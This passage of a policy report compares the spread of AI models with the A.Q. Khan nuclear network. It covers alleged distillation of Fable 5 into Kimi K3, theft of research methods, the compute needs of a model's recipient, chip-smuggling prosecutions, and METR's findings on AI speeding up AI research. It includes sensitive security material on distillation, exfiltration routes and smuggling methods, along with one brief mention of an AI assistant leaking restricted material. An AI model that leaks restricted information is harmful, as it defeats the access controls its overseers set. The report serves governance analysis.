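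The first public accusation about Kimi K3 came in July 2026, a week after the model's launch, when Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had targeted Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) includes his reply and quotes AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed to the lack of published evidence.

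Xian's dates are doubtful. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, First Public Mythos Model* gives the launch date as 9 June, which would have left Moonshot 36 days. That is still too short to train a frontier model from scratch, so Xian is right that K3 cannot simply be a copy of Fable 5. But developers usually add examples of good answers near the end of training, after the long and expensive initial phase. Five weeks is enough to collect and use such examples, especially for a company that already had the accounts. Fable 5 redirected suspected distillation requests to an older model, but FoxxeLabs does not report how well this defence worked.

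The accusation is therefore plausible if it means that Fable 5 data improved K3 in its last stage, but much less so as an explanation of K3 as a whole. Moonshot had been building large models for some time, and some of the experts in Shen's article pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

China's government rejected the September advisory the day after it appeared. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. She also said that she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). Her answer was therefore a general denial that did not address the evidence.

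A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry argued the point in more detail, calling distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatening countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The spokesperson defended the practice without quite denying that it took place.

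The law gives the ministry some support. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026) reports that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, so American companies have lobbied their government instead of suing. Several of Shen's experts added that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. A distiller breaks the developer's terms of use and may obtain accounts by fraud, but the developer itself supplies the answers. This somewhat resembles the way URENCO's Dutch partner gave Khan the centrifuge papers to translate.

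### How much does distillation contribute?

No published study appears to have measured how much distillation adds to a rival's model. One way to measure it would be to train the same model with and without another developer's answers, but only the accused companies could do this for the models in question, and they have no reason to publish the results. Anthropic says that the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. But a large campaign shows that a company values the data, not how much the data improved its model.

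In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood pointed out that DeepSeek's own publications described using external data to improve R1. That data could have come from many sources, so the description is consistent with distillation from an American model but does not prove it.

Distilled answers on the scale Anthropic reported cannot replace the initial training of a large model. As a rough calculation, if the 16 million exchanges in its report averaged 1,000 tokens each, the three developers together took 16 billion tokens from Claude, which fits the agencies' "billions". RAND repeats a rumour that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on more than 10 terabytes of data, which at about four bytes per token would be 2.5 trillion tokens, over 150 times as many. Distilled answers can still make a big difference in the later stages of training, because those stages use far less data and techniques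 applied then can greatly improve a model at low cost.

The data is also cheap. According to FoxxeLabs, Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens at launch. At that price a billion tokens would cost $50,000, and the agencies write that the Chinese companies paid less by sharing subscriptions. Even 20 billion tokens would cost about $1 million, while developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions. A company that already has a good base model would find the data worth buying even for a modest improvement.

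Distillation probably helps a developer follow more than lead. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower". A model trained on another model's answers has no obvious way to learn from them abilities that the other model lacks, though its developer may add improvements.

If the claim about K3 is correct, the case is an AI example of secondary proliferation, and faster than any of Khan's. Some of Fable 5's ability would have passed from a closed American model to a Chinese one within weeks, and then to everyone who downloaded K3's weights. Anthropic had warned in February that publishing distilled models would multiply the risk in this way. A model with public weights certainly passes its abilities to anyone who downloads it, but the transfer from Fable 5 to K3 is alleged, and how much ability K3 gained from it is unknown.

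A secret model would be much harder to distill, because distillers need a model's answers, and a project that sold no access and kept its model offline would give them none. An insider could still save a large collection of answers, or a government might share limited access with an ally that then distilled the model. But the easy method, opening accounts and paying for answers, works only if the model is on sale.

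### Methods, papers and people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for methods that materially improve AI systems. Some apply to the initial training, such as a new network design or a better way of selecting data. Others improve a model after training, or make it cheaper and more capable in use.

Such insights can greatly reduce the hardware a developer needs. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models fell by half about every eight months, according to studies that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At this rate, a developer that obtained two years' worth of a rival's methods could reach the same performance with one-eighth of the compute. The rate is an average over many improvements, and stealing any single idea would usually save far less.

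Insights are harder to contain than weights because they exist in so many places and can be very small. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in code, internal documents, messages and slides, and in the heads of everyone who works with them. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the attention mechanism, the idea at the centre of nearly all current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. If a developer limited outgoing data to one megabit a second, a trillion-parameter model would take three months to copy out, but a page of text would take a fraction of a second.

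Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. A simple trick can be worth more than a large training system, but the system's tens of thousands of lines of code give it some natural protection that the trick lacks.

Some insights spread without a leak because developers publish them. Google researchers described the attention-based design in a public paper in 2017, and the use of human feedback to train models became public the same year. Outsiders can also partly infer a model's design from its test results, answers and response time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Once such models were on sale, competitors could see that the approach worked and start looking for their own version. The first atomic explosions similarly showed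 other governments that a bomb could work.

It is well documented that developers learn from each other's published methods and visible results, but secret transfers through staff are much harder to trace. An employee who changes jobs may pass on an idea without intending to, and the new employer may not know where it came from. Anthropic's exposure of its source code in 2026 was unusual because outsiders could see it happen.

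To assess the secret routes, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI research and security, ten of them in person at a workshop in May 2025. The team identified 44 ways an attacker might acquire insights. Six of these apply only to insights and do not appear in RAND's earlier study of weights. The experts judged which routes each class of attacker could use. They were most concerned about human contact, including employees whom attackers recruit and staff who reveal too much in conversation or at conferences. They thought even amateurs could exploit several routes, such as former employees and badly configured systems, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

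The ratings come from only twenty experts and are opinions about what attackers could do, not evidence from actual attacks. People who work in security may also overestimate threats. Still, the emphasis on people fits the history of centrifuges, in which Khan's own move from the Netherlands to Pakistan transferred more of the technology than any single shipment did.

The defences for insights use the same five levels as those for weights, but place more demands on staff at each level. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypting devices and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, the developer divides its research into formal compartments and runs a programme to detect disloyal employees. Level 4 adds strict rules on foreign travel, screening of people leaving secure areas, and technical barriers that stop even privileged users from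 reading another compartment's files. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work remotely on the protected insights, and some staff may have to live on site.

The experts agreed on the need for compartments and on most of levels 1 and 2. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered physical security essential, while some from cybersecurity considered it poor value. They also disagreed about whether the strictest measures would be worth the loss of productivity. Level 5 is designed to keep research areas apart, but AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

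A secret state project might accept these drawbacks more readily than a company would. It would not publish papers or sell a product whose behaviour could reveal its methods, and a government can vet its employees and restrict where they travel. But it would still need researchers who understood how the model worked, and they would keep that knowledge when they left. An AI assistant with wide access to the project's code might also reveal restricted material to someone without permission to see it.

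Recipients vary much more in what they can do with a method than in what they can do with a stolen model. A training method is of little direct use to someone without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such a person could still sell it to someone better equipped. The Tinners likewise could not use their warhead plans themselves but could have sold them.

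## What does the recipient of a copied model still need?

Libya received centrifuge drawings, a bomb design and crates of parts, but it never enriched any uranium because it lacked trained people and industry. The most obvious limit for the recipient of a copied AI model is computing power. How much the recipient needs depends on whether it wants to run one copy, run the model on a scale that matters strategically, or train a better successor.

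### Chips for one copy and for 10,000

A model has to fit entirely in the memory of the chips that run it to answer at a useful speed. Moonshot's Kimi K2, whose size is public, fills about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Nvidia's published specifications give its H100 chip 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill about 12.5 chips. H100s usually come in servers of eight. Two servers have 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on.

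Sixteen H100s are cheap for a state and affordable for many companies. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by an American research group, lists one case of about 5,600 H100s worth $140 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, 16 chips cost $400,000. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, but 16 would still cost less than $1 million. The two servers holding the chips draw about 20 kilowatts at most, which an ordinary office building can supply.

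One copy of a model can work on many tasks at once. If each copy handled 50 at a time, which is only an assumption, a recipient could run 10,000 tasks in parallel with 200 copies. Running 10,000 separate copies instead would take 160,000 chips, costing $4 billion and drawing about 200 megawatts before cooling.

| Aim | Copies | H100 chips | Cost of chips | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
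| One copy | 1 | 16 | $400,000 | 20 kilowatts |
| 10,000 parallel tasks, 50 per copy | 200 | 3,200 | $80 million | 4 megawatts |
| 10,000 copies | 10,000 | 160,000 | $4 billion | 200 megawatts |

These figures leave out buildings, networking and staff. Newer chips with more memory would reduce the number needed. The differences between the rows would stay about the same. Almost any government could pay for the first row and many could pay for the second, but the third would be a major national project.

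Nobody has established how many copies would matter strategically. Ten thousand parallel tasks might be enough for a large hacking campaign but not for transforming an economy. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. Developers have a large advantage in scale. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says AI companies use their own models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. His figure is a loose remark, not a measurement, but the difference in compute explains how a thief could have the same model as its maker and get much less done with it.

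Training a successor requires even more. A recipient can fine-tune its copy with relatively little computing power, but that only adapts the existing model. To train a new frontier model, it would need data and methods that do not come with the weights, and enough chips for experiments as well as the final training run. At the end of 2025, xAI, a leading American developer, had computing power equal to roughly 660,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Some of a developer's chips serve customers, so a secret project could manage with fewer, but it would still need far more than two servers.

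### How restricted chips reach China

A state under export controls cannot simply order 160,000 chips. China is the best-documented case, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to it since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025 (90 per cent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total computing power. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

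The US Justice Department announced the Operation Gatekeeper cases in December 2025. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million. Prosecutors also charged two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. They allege that the network bought chips through straw purchasers, relabelled them with an invented brand and declared them as generic computer parts. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China. At $25,000 each, those chips would be worth about $44 million, so the $160 million probably includes goods that never arrived.

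The largest alleged scheme appears in a March 2026 indictment of three men, including Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy servers worth about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025 while claiming to be their final user. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Prosecutors say the defendants put thousands of dummy servers in warehouses for inspectors to find, and that cameras recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

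Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion corresponds to about 80,000 chips, which together have the computing power of 141,000 H100s. If the allegations are true and most of those chips arrived, this one scheme supplied China with much of the hardware for 10,000 copies of a model the size of K2.

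Smaller purchases are harder to notice. C4ADS, a Washington research group that works from public records, found in *Covert Compute* (2026) that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS thinks these figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the records named explicitly. The totals are much smaller than those in the Supermicro allegations, but the 56 chips could hold three copies of K2 if each had as much memory as an H100.

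C4ADS also found that the owners of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, may have ties to China. Megaspeed rents chips to Chinese companies and may also have smuggled some into China, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. US rules generally allowed such renting when Epoch AI published its study in April 2026.

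Developers can also take their data to chips in another country. Fortune (2025) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build models in data centres there and bring them home. The holder of a stolen or forbidden model could rent chips the same way, but would have to put the weights on someone else's machines, where the owner or an intelligence service might copy them.

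### Khan's middlemen and the chip smugglers

Chip smugglers use many of the methods that Khan's middlemen used. The shipping papers for the cargo ship BBC China listed centrifuge components as "used machine parts", and much of Khan's trade went through Dubai's free-trade zone. On 15 October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers with AI chips, worth $12.2 million, in the free-trade zone of the country's main airport. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), the shipping papers falsely described the servers as electric components. Officials suspect a syndicate was behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers.

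Front companies also appear in both trades. A letter from Senator Cotton's office describes near-empty Megaspeed offices in Malaysia and Singapore, where the few employees rarely saw the company's executives. It also describes a Malaysian data centre where US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes. None of this proves smuggling, since a new data centre would also have unopened boxes of chips.

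Khan's network made centrifuge parts at its SCOPE factory in Malaysia, but in the chip trade the country is mainly a transit point and a place to rent computing power. In 2025, under pressure from Washington, Malaysia began requiring permits for shipping advanced American AI chips. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that the United States added its own licensing requirements for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil on 16 November 2026.

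Chip smugglers have an easier job than Khan had. His network needed a workshop for each type of centrifuge part and never managed to make the steel rotors for Libya. A smuggled chip is a finished, tested product from a factory that makes millions. There are also many more sellers. A 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation, cited by Epoch AI, found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips on online marketplaces, and selling them is legal inside China. Arresting one leader would therefore disrupt this trade less than Khan's arrest disrupted his network.

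According to Gerut, Nvidia argues that diverted systems are "a recipe for failure" because it gives them no service or support. The company has a commercial interest in making smuggling look futile. Lack of support might matter to a buyer without experienced engineers, as it did to Libya, but it has not discouraged Chinese buyers much.

Large purchases of chips leave a trail, as purchases of centrifuge parts did. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Customs figures from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain that way. A recipient that wants to run only one copy may leave no trail, because it could use 16 chips it already owned or buy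 them from a dealer who sells a few dozen a month.

### A model that helps its new holder

Khan's customers could buy centrifuges and drawings without learning metallurgy or the reasons for the designers' choices. A capable AI model can write the software needed to run it, find faults in that software and explain both to the people in charge. It could therefore supply some of the tacit knowledge that nuclear buyers lacked, though it might not be able to explain how its developer trained it.

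Whether a copy could also help its new holder build a successor depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test results, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

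The doubling is a very uncertain central estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks. METR also says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the main reasons for METR's conclusion. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, even a description of how Anthropic works with its models could help a rival.

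Anthropic's own estimates were only slightly lower. Its public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version put the central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause.

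METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic first wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

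### How much of the speed-up would a recipient get?

METR measured what happens when a leading company uses its own models, with experienced researchers and a great deal of computing power. A recipient with the same model and much less of everything else would gain less. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a way to estimate how much less, using a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

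*software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45*

Research labour includes work by both people and AI, and R&D compute is the computing power used to test their ideas. If AI doubles a company's research labour and the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress doubles. If the company has no more chips to add, doubling research labour raises progress by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

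Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so part of the acceleration METR credits to AI is due to compute. Under the formula's weights, AI itself accounts for 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent, or 44 per cent of the whole acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, notes that the calculation assumes each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last, a weakness Tadepalli concedes. If the price rises steeply, AI deserves more of the credit.

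The number of chips a recipient has matters more than how the credit is divided between labour and compute. By the formula, a recipient with the same research labour as the original developer but a tenth of its R&D compute would progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35 per cent, of the developer's pace. But AI researchers also run on chips, and if the recipient had only a tenth of the labour as well, its pace would fall to a tenth. These results are rough, because the exponents are guesses and the formula may not hold for such large differences. Still, they suggest that a stolen model would not let a recipient with far fewer chips overtake the developer.

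AI also speeds up overall research progress less than it speeds up engineering. *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates METR's assessment, estimated that engineers were working 1.6 times as fast with AI but that overall progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better methods, and progress also comes from larger training runs and more data. METR's figure of two suggests that the overall effect has grown a lot since then, but the reasons for the gap remain. In a passage of the assessment quoted by Barlark, one Anthropic researcher reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

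According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Anthropic can buy more chips when experiments have to wait for computing power, which a covert recipient could not easily do. So a recipient might hit a bottleneck even if Anthropic does not.

There is less evidence about the need for skilled staff. No public study appears to have given the same model to an experienced group and an inexperienced one and compared their progress in training a new frontier model. A model might help novices more, because it would supply expertise they lack, or less, if none of them could tell a promising result from a misleading one. As models get better at these judgements, a shortage of researchers should matter less, and chips will be a larger part of what limits a recipient.

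### Falling costs

The hardware that a recipient needs for a given level of performance is also getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price at which any model reached a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

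Prices fall fastest for new capabilities, at about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition removes it. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins and does not mean that less hardware is needed. They also warn that test scores imperfectly measure what AI costs in use.

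The holder of one stolen model would not get the whole reduction. Much of it presumably comes from newer models that reach the same score with less computation, while the stolen weights stay the same size. By Roodman and Bye's measure, the price of AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of the change. To get the full 13-fold annual reduction, a recipient would have to distil its copy into a smaller model or obtain newer methods. If it did get the full reduction, the cost of the hardware it needs would fall from $4 billion to about $300 million in a year and $24 million in two.

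Training is also getting cheaper, though apparently more slowly. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites a projection that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. Kembery argues that AI rules have relied on dangerous models needing large, visible data centres, and that smaller, more efficient models could undermine this approach.

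An agreement that halted frontier research would probably slow these savings, because many of them come from that research, so a secret model might need expensive hardware for longer. But Kembery also describes a possible "slipstream effect", in which frontier models find ways to reach dangerous capabilities with less compute. A recipient could use a stolen model to look for these methods even if it had too few chips to train a successor.

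## Why would the holder of a secret success pass it on?

Copying the weights of a large model takes hours, but a government that had trained a forbidden model would still need a reason to give a copy away. If it had no reason, the model would spread only if a thief or a member of the government's staff took it. Accounts differ on whether Khan acted for the state or on his own. Pakistan blames one disobedient scientist, while Khan later said that the army knew.

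### What Khan and Pakistan stood to gain

Money is the simplest motive. Libya alone reportedly paid more than $100 million, and Lin, in *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*, repeats reports that Khan made millions. Khan told a British newspaper in May 2008 that he had never sold nuclear secrets or profited from them, according to AP's *Pakistani nuclear scientist says he was forced to confess to giving Iran* (2008). Libya's payments make it very hard to believe that he sold nothing, but his claim that he didn't profit is harder to check, because the same money had to pay workshops and middlemen in several countries.

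Albright and Hinderstein also cite pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology as motives. Khan had long argued that Muslim countries were entitled to the bomb, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005), and he reportedly told Pakistani intelligence officers that he wanted them to be more secure. These convictions may have made selling easier for him, but they did not limit the network to Muslim buyers. North Korea was a customer, and in 1989 Gotthard Lerch, one of Khan's associates, offered centrifuge designs to South Africa's apartheid government, which thought the price too high, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing the Hype* (2010).

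Some of Khan's partners also believed in what they were doing. When British customs officers asked Peter Griffin, who worked with Khan for over 25 years, whether he knew he was helping a weapons programme, he replied that "if everyone's got a big stick that's more security for the world". *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007) quotes this along with the reasoning of many Western suppliers: "If we do not do it, others will." These are excuses from people who were making money, but a disaffected AI researcher could use them just as well.

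Prestige is harder to document as a motive. Khan's laboratory competed with Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, which was developing the bomb itself, and the handwritten notes found in Libya include remarks that mock the commission's work. Missile cooperation with North Korea helped Khan compete, because his laboratory used it to develop the Ghauri missile and could then offer the army both the uranium for a bomb and a way to deliver it.

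Pakistan as a whole needed the missiles and was short of foreign currency. Laufer suggests that a currency crisis in 1996 made barter attractive. Benazir Bhutto, prime minister until that year, thought it "quite possible" that a swap took place in 1998, when Pakistan was in financial trouble after its nuclear tests. Musharraf denied any swap and said, "We paid for each and every item that we got from North Korea." Both statements appear in Mishra's *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (2006), a study from an Indian defence institute. Neither speaker was neutral, since Bhutto was describing a period when her rivals governed and Musharraf was defending his own army.

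### Did Khan act alone?

In his televised confession of February 2004, Khan said that the government had never given "any kind of authorisation". Ten days earlier, Musharraf had said that the scientists worked unsupervised because the programme "could succeed only if there was total autonomy and nobody knew". Clary reached a similar conclusion in a thesis that Dawn summarised, calling Khan a "rogue actor outside of state oversight". He argued that the state had not taken part because the sales were too dangerous for Pakistan and brought it too little in return. That argument is strong for Libya but weaker for North Korea, which had missiles that Pakistan wanted.

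Khan later changed his account. According to CBS News' *Khan*, he told the Associated Press in July 2008 that the army had overseen a shipment of centrifuges that left on a North Korean plane in 2000. By then he had spent four years under house arrest and had good reason to spread the blame. But the day before his confession, according to Mishra, the Washington Post had already reported Khan telling investigators that Musharraf and two earlier army chiefs, Abdul Waheed and Jehangir Karamat, knew about and approved of his dealings with North Korea.

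The most specific evidence is a letter dated 1998, apparently from a North Korean official, that describes payments of $3 million to Karamat and of $500,000 and some jewellery to another general, according to Reuters' *N Korea bribed Pakistan for nuclear secrets* (2011). The accused officers called the report "totally false". KUNC's *Papers Show North Korean Bribes For Pakistan's Nuclear Know-How* (2011) reports that some Western intelligence officials thought the letter authentic, while Pakistani officials said it was a fake.

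*Pakistan's Nuclear Bomb*, a 2019 London Review of Books review of a history by Hassan Abbas, calls the story's provenance "rock-solid" because Khan gave the letter to a journalist who had known him since the 1970s. That is too generous, since the letter still came from Khan, who benefited from it more than anyone. Even a genuine letter would not settle who wanted the deal. Generals who had to be bribed were presumably not carrying out a national strategy, although the review adds that the money was meant for secret army funds.

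Circumstantial evidence also points to the army. Military staff from the laboratory travelled with Khan to North Korea, and Laufer notes that programmes under the defence ministry were exempt from normal export controls. Mishra finds it inconceivable that nuclear equipment could leave such heavily guarded sites without official approval. This argument is good for the used centrifuges that came from Pakistan, but it doesn't apply to parts that a Malaysian factory made and Tahir shipped from Dubai.

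In the Iranian case, some officials apparently approved a small transfer and Khan's network later made larger ones. According to the London Review of Books, General Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, allowed nuclear contacts with Iran in the mid-1980s but told his officials to hand over nothing substantial. He may have wanted the contacts so that he could offer to end them if Washington threatened sanctions. Bhutto, who first took office in 1988, said she heard of the arrangement only in autumn 1989, when Iran's president mentioned it to her at a conference. Her own president and army chief then claimed to know nothing about it.

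According to the Carnegie Endowment, Albright believes that the North Korean transfers had some support from Khan's superiors, while the Libyan sales and most of the Iranian ones did not. His view fits the evidence better than either Pakistan's account or Khan's. It also agrees with a judgement, quoted by Mian, that Khan was both an official and an independent businessman, "in varying degrees according to the circumstances". Mian suspects that Pakistan's leaders chose not to ask, so that they could deny everything if Washington confronted them.

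### Does Kroenig's theory explain the sales?

In *Exporting the Bomb*, a companion to his study of the buyers discussed earlier, Kroenig (2009) explains why a government would help another get nuclear weapons by arguing that their spread hurts strong states more than weak ones. He defines strength as the ability to invade the country that might get the bomb. A strong state loses that option once the country is armed, and its threats become less credible. It may be drawn into regional crises, it has to spend more on watching the new nuclear power, and its allies need its protection less. A state that could never have invaded has none of these problems, and it gains if the newly armed country constrains a stronger rival.

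Kroenig predicts that a state is more likely to give sensitive help if it is weak compared with the recipient, if the two share an enemy, and if it does not depend on a superpower for its security. He repeated these predictions in a 2010 summary for the Cato Institute.

He tested these explanations on a dataset of nuclear assistance from 1951 to 2000. The supplier's strategic position mattered most, and the data did not support economic explanations. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to supply help, according to Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008). Such transfers are rare, so a few doubtful cases could change the results, as in his study of the buyers.

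The theory works best for France, which helped Israel because both saw Egypt as an enemy. Wellerstein (2012), in a review of *Exporting the Bomb*, is sceptical of statistical models of political choices but finds that the French archives support the argument. The theory also explains some refusals to help. According to Michael's review of the same book, Argentina considered supplying Libya with reprocessing facilities in 1985 but backed out under American pressure.

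Pakistan fits less well. In Michael's summary of the argument, Pakistan's leaders felt abandoned by the United States after the Afghan war, faced sanctions after the 1998 tests, and saw a benefit in strengthening America's enemies. Aslam Beg, the former army chief, has said much the same. But the first deal with Iran dates from 1987, when Pakistan was receiving large amounts of American aid and, by Kroenig's third prediction, should have held back. Iran is also Pakistan's neighbour, so an Iranian bomb would have worried Pakistan more than an Israeli one worried France.

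A more basic problem is that Kroenig defines sensitive assistance as state-sponsored, as the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* notes. Treating Khan's sales as evidence for the theory therefore assumes that the state sponsored them, which is disputed. Wellerstein doubts that one strategic logic can describe a state as divided as Pakistan, and adds that a sum too small to interest a government may be very tempting to an individual. The theory therefore explains part of the North Korean trade, and perhaps why Zia and Beg were willing to deal with Iran at all, but very little about Libya, where the gains went to Khan and his partners.

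### What sharing would cost a secret AI project

These motives can be applied to AI only by inference, but they suggest that the leader has little reason to share. France kept the full use of its own bomb after helping Israel, whereas a government with a decisive AI system would lose much of its advantage as soon as a rival had the same one. By Kroenig's reasoning, that government would also be the strong state, with the most to lose from spread. The state most likely to share is one that lags behind, because it would lose little by giving its model to others and would narrow the leader's advantage over everyone.

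Sharing would also risk exposing the violation. Any recipient could inform on the government, and some of Khan's associates worked for the CIA. Pakistan had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so having a bomb did not break it, but a government that had signed an AI agreement and trained a forbidden model would be in breach before it shared anything. Kroenig's finding about treaty members offers little reassurance here, because a covert violator is a member that has already decided to cheat.

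Alliances could still lead a government to share its model. A government with good researchers but too few chips might offer its model to a partner with spare data centres, much as Pakistan seems to have offered centrifuges to a partner with missiles. The partner would then hold the weights on its own machines. Allies can also press for a share. According to CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation*, the United States agreed to give West Germany sensitive nuclear technology to avoid alienating it, even though Kroenig's theory predicts that a superpower would refuse. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme for a few years, then decided that a Chinese bomb was against its interests, but it could not take back what it had already taught.

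A government could avoid that mistake by selling access instead of weights. An ally would send in its tasks and receive the answers, and the owner could cut it off at any time. Khan couldn't do this, because buyers kept the drawings he sold them. Zia tried to keep similar control with his instruction to give Iran only a little, but it failed. Access to an AI model should be easier to limit, though the ally would learn that the model existed and might distil it.

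### Insiders, rival agencies and thieves

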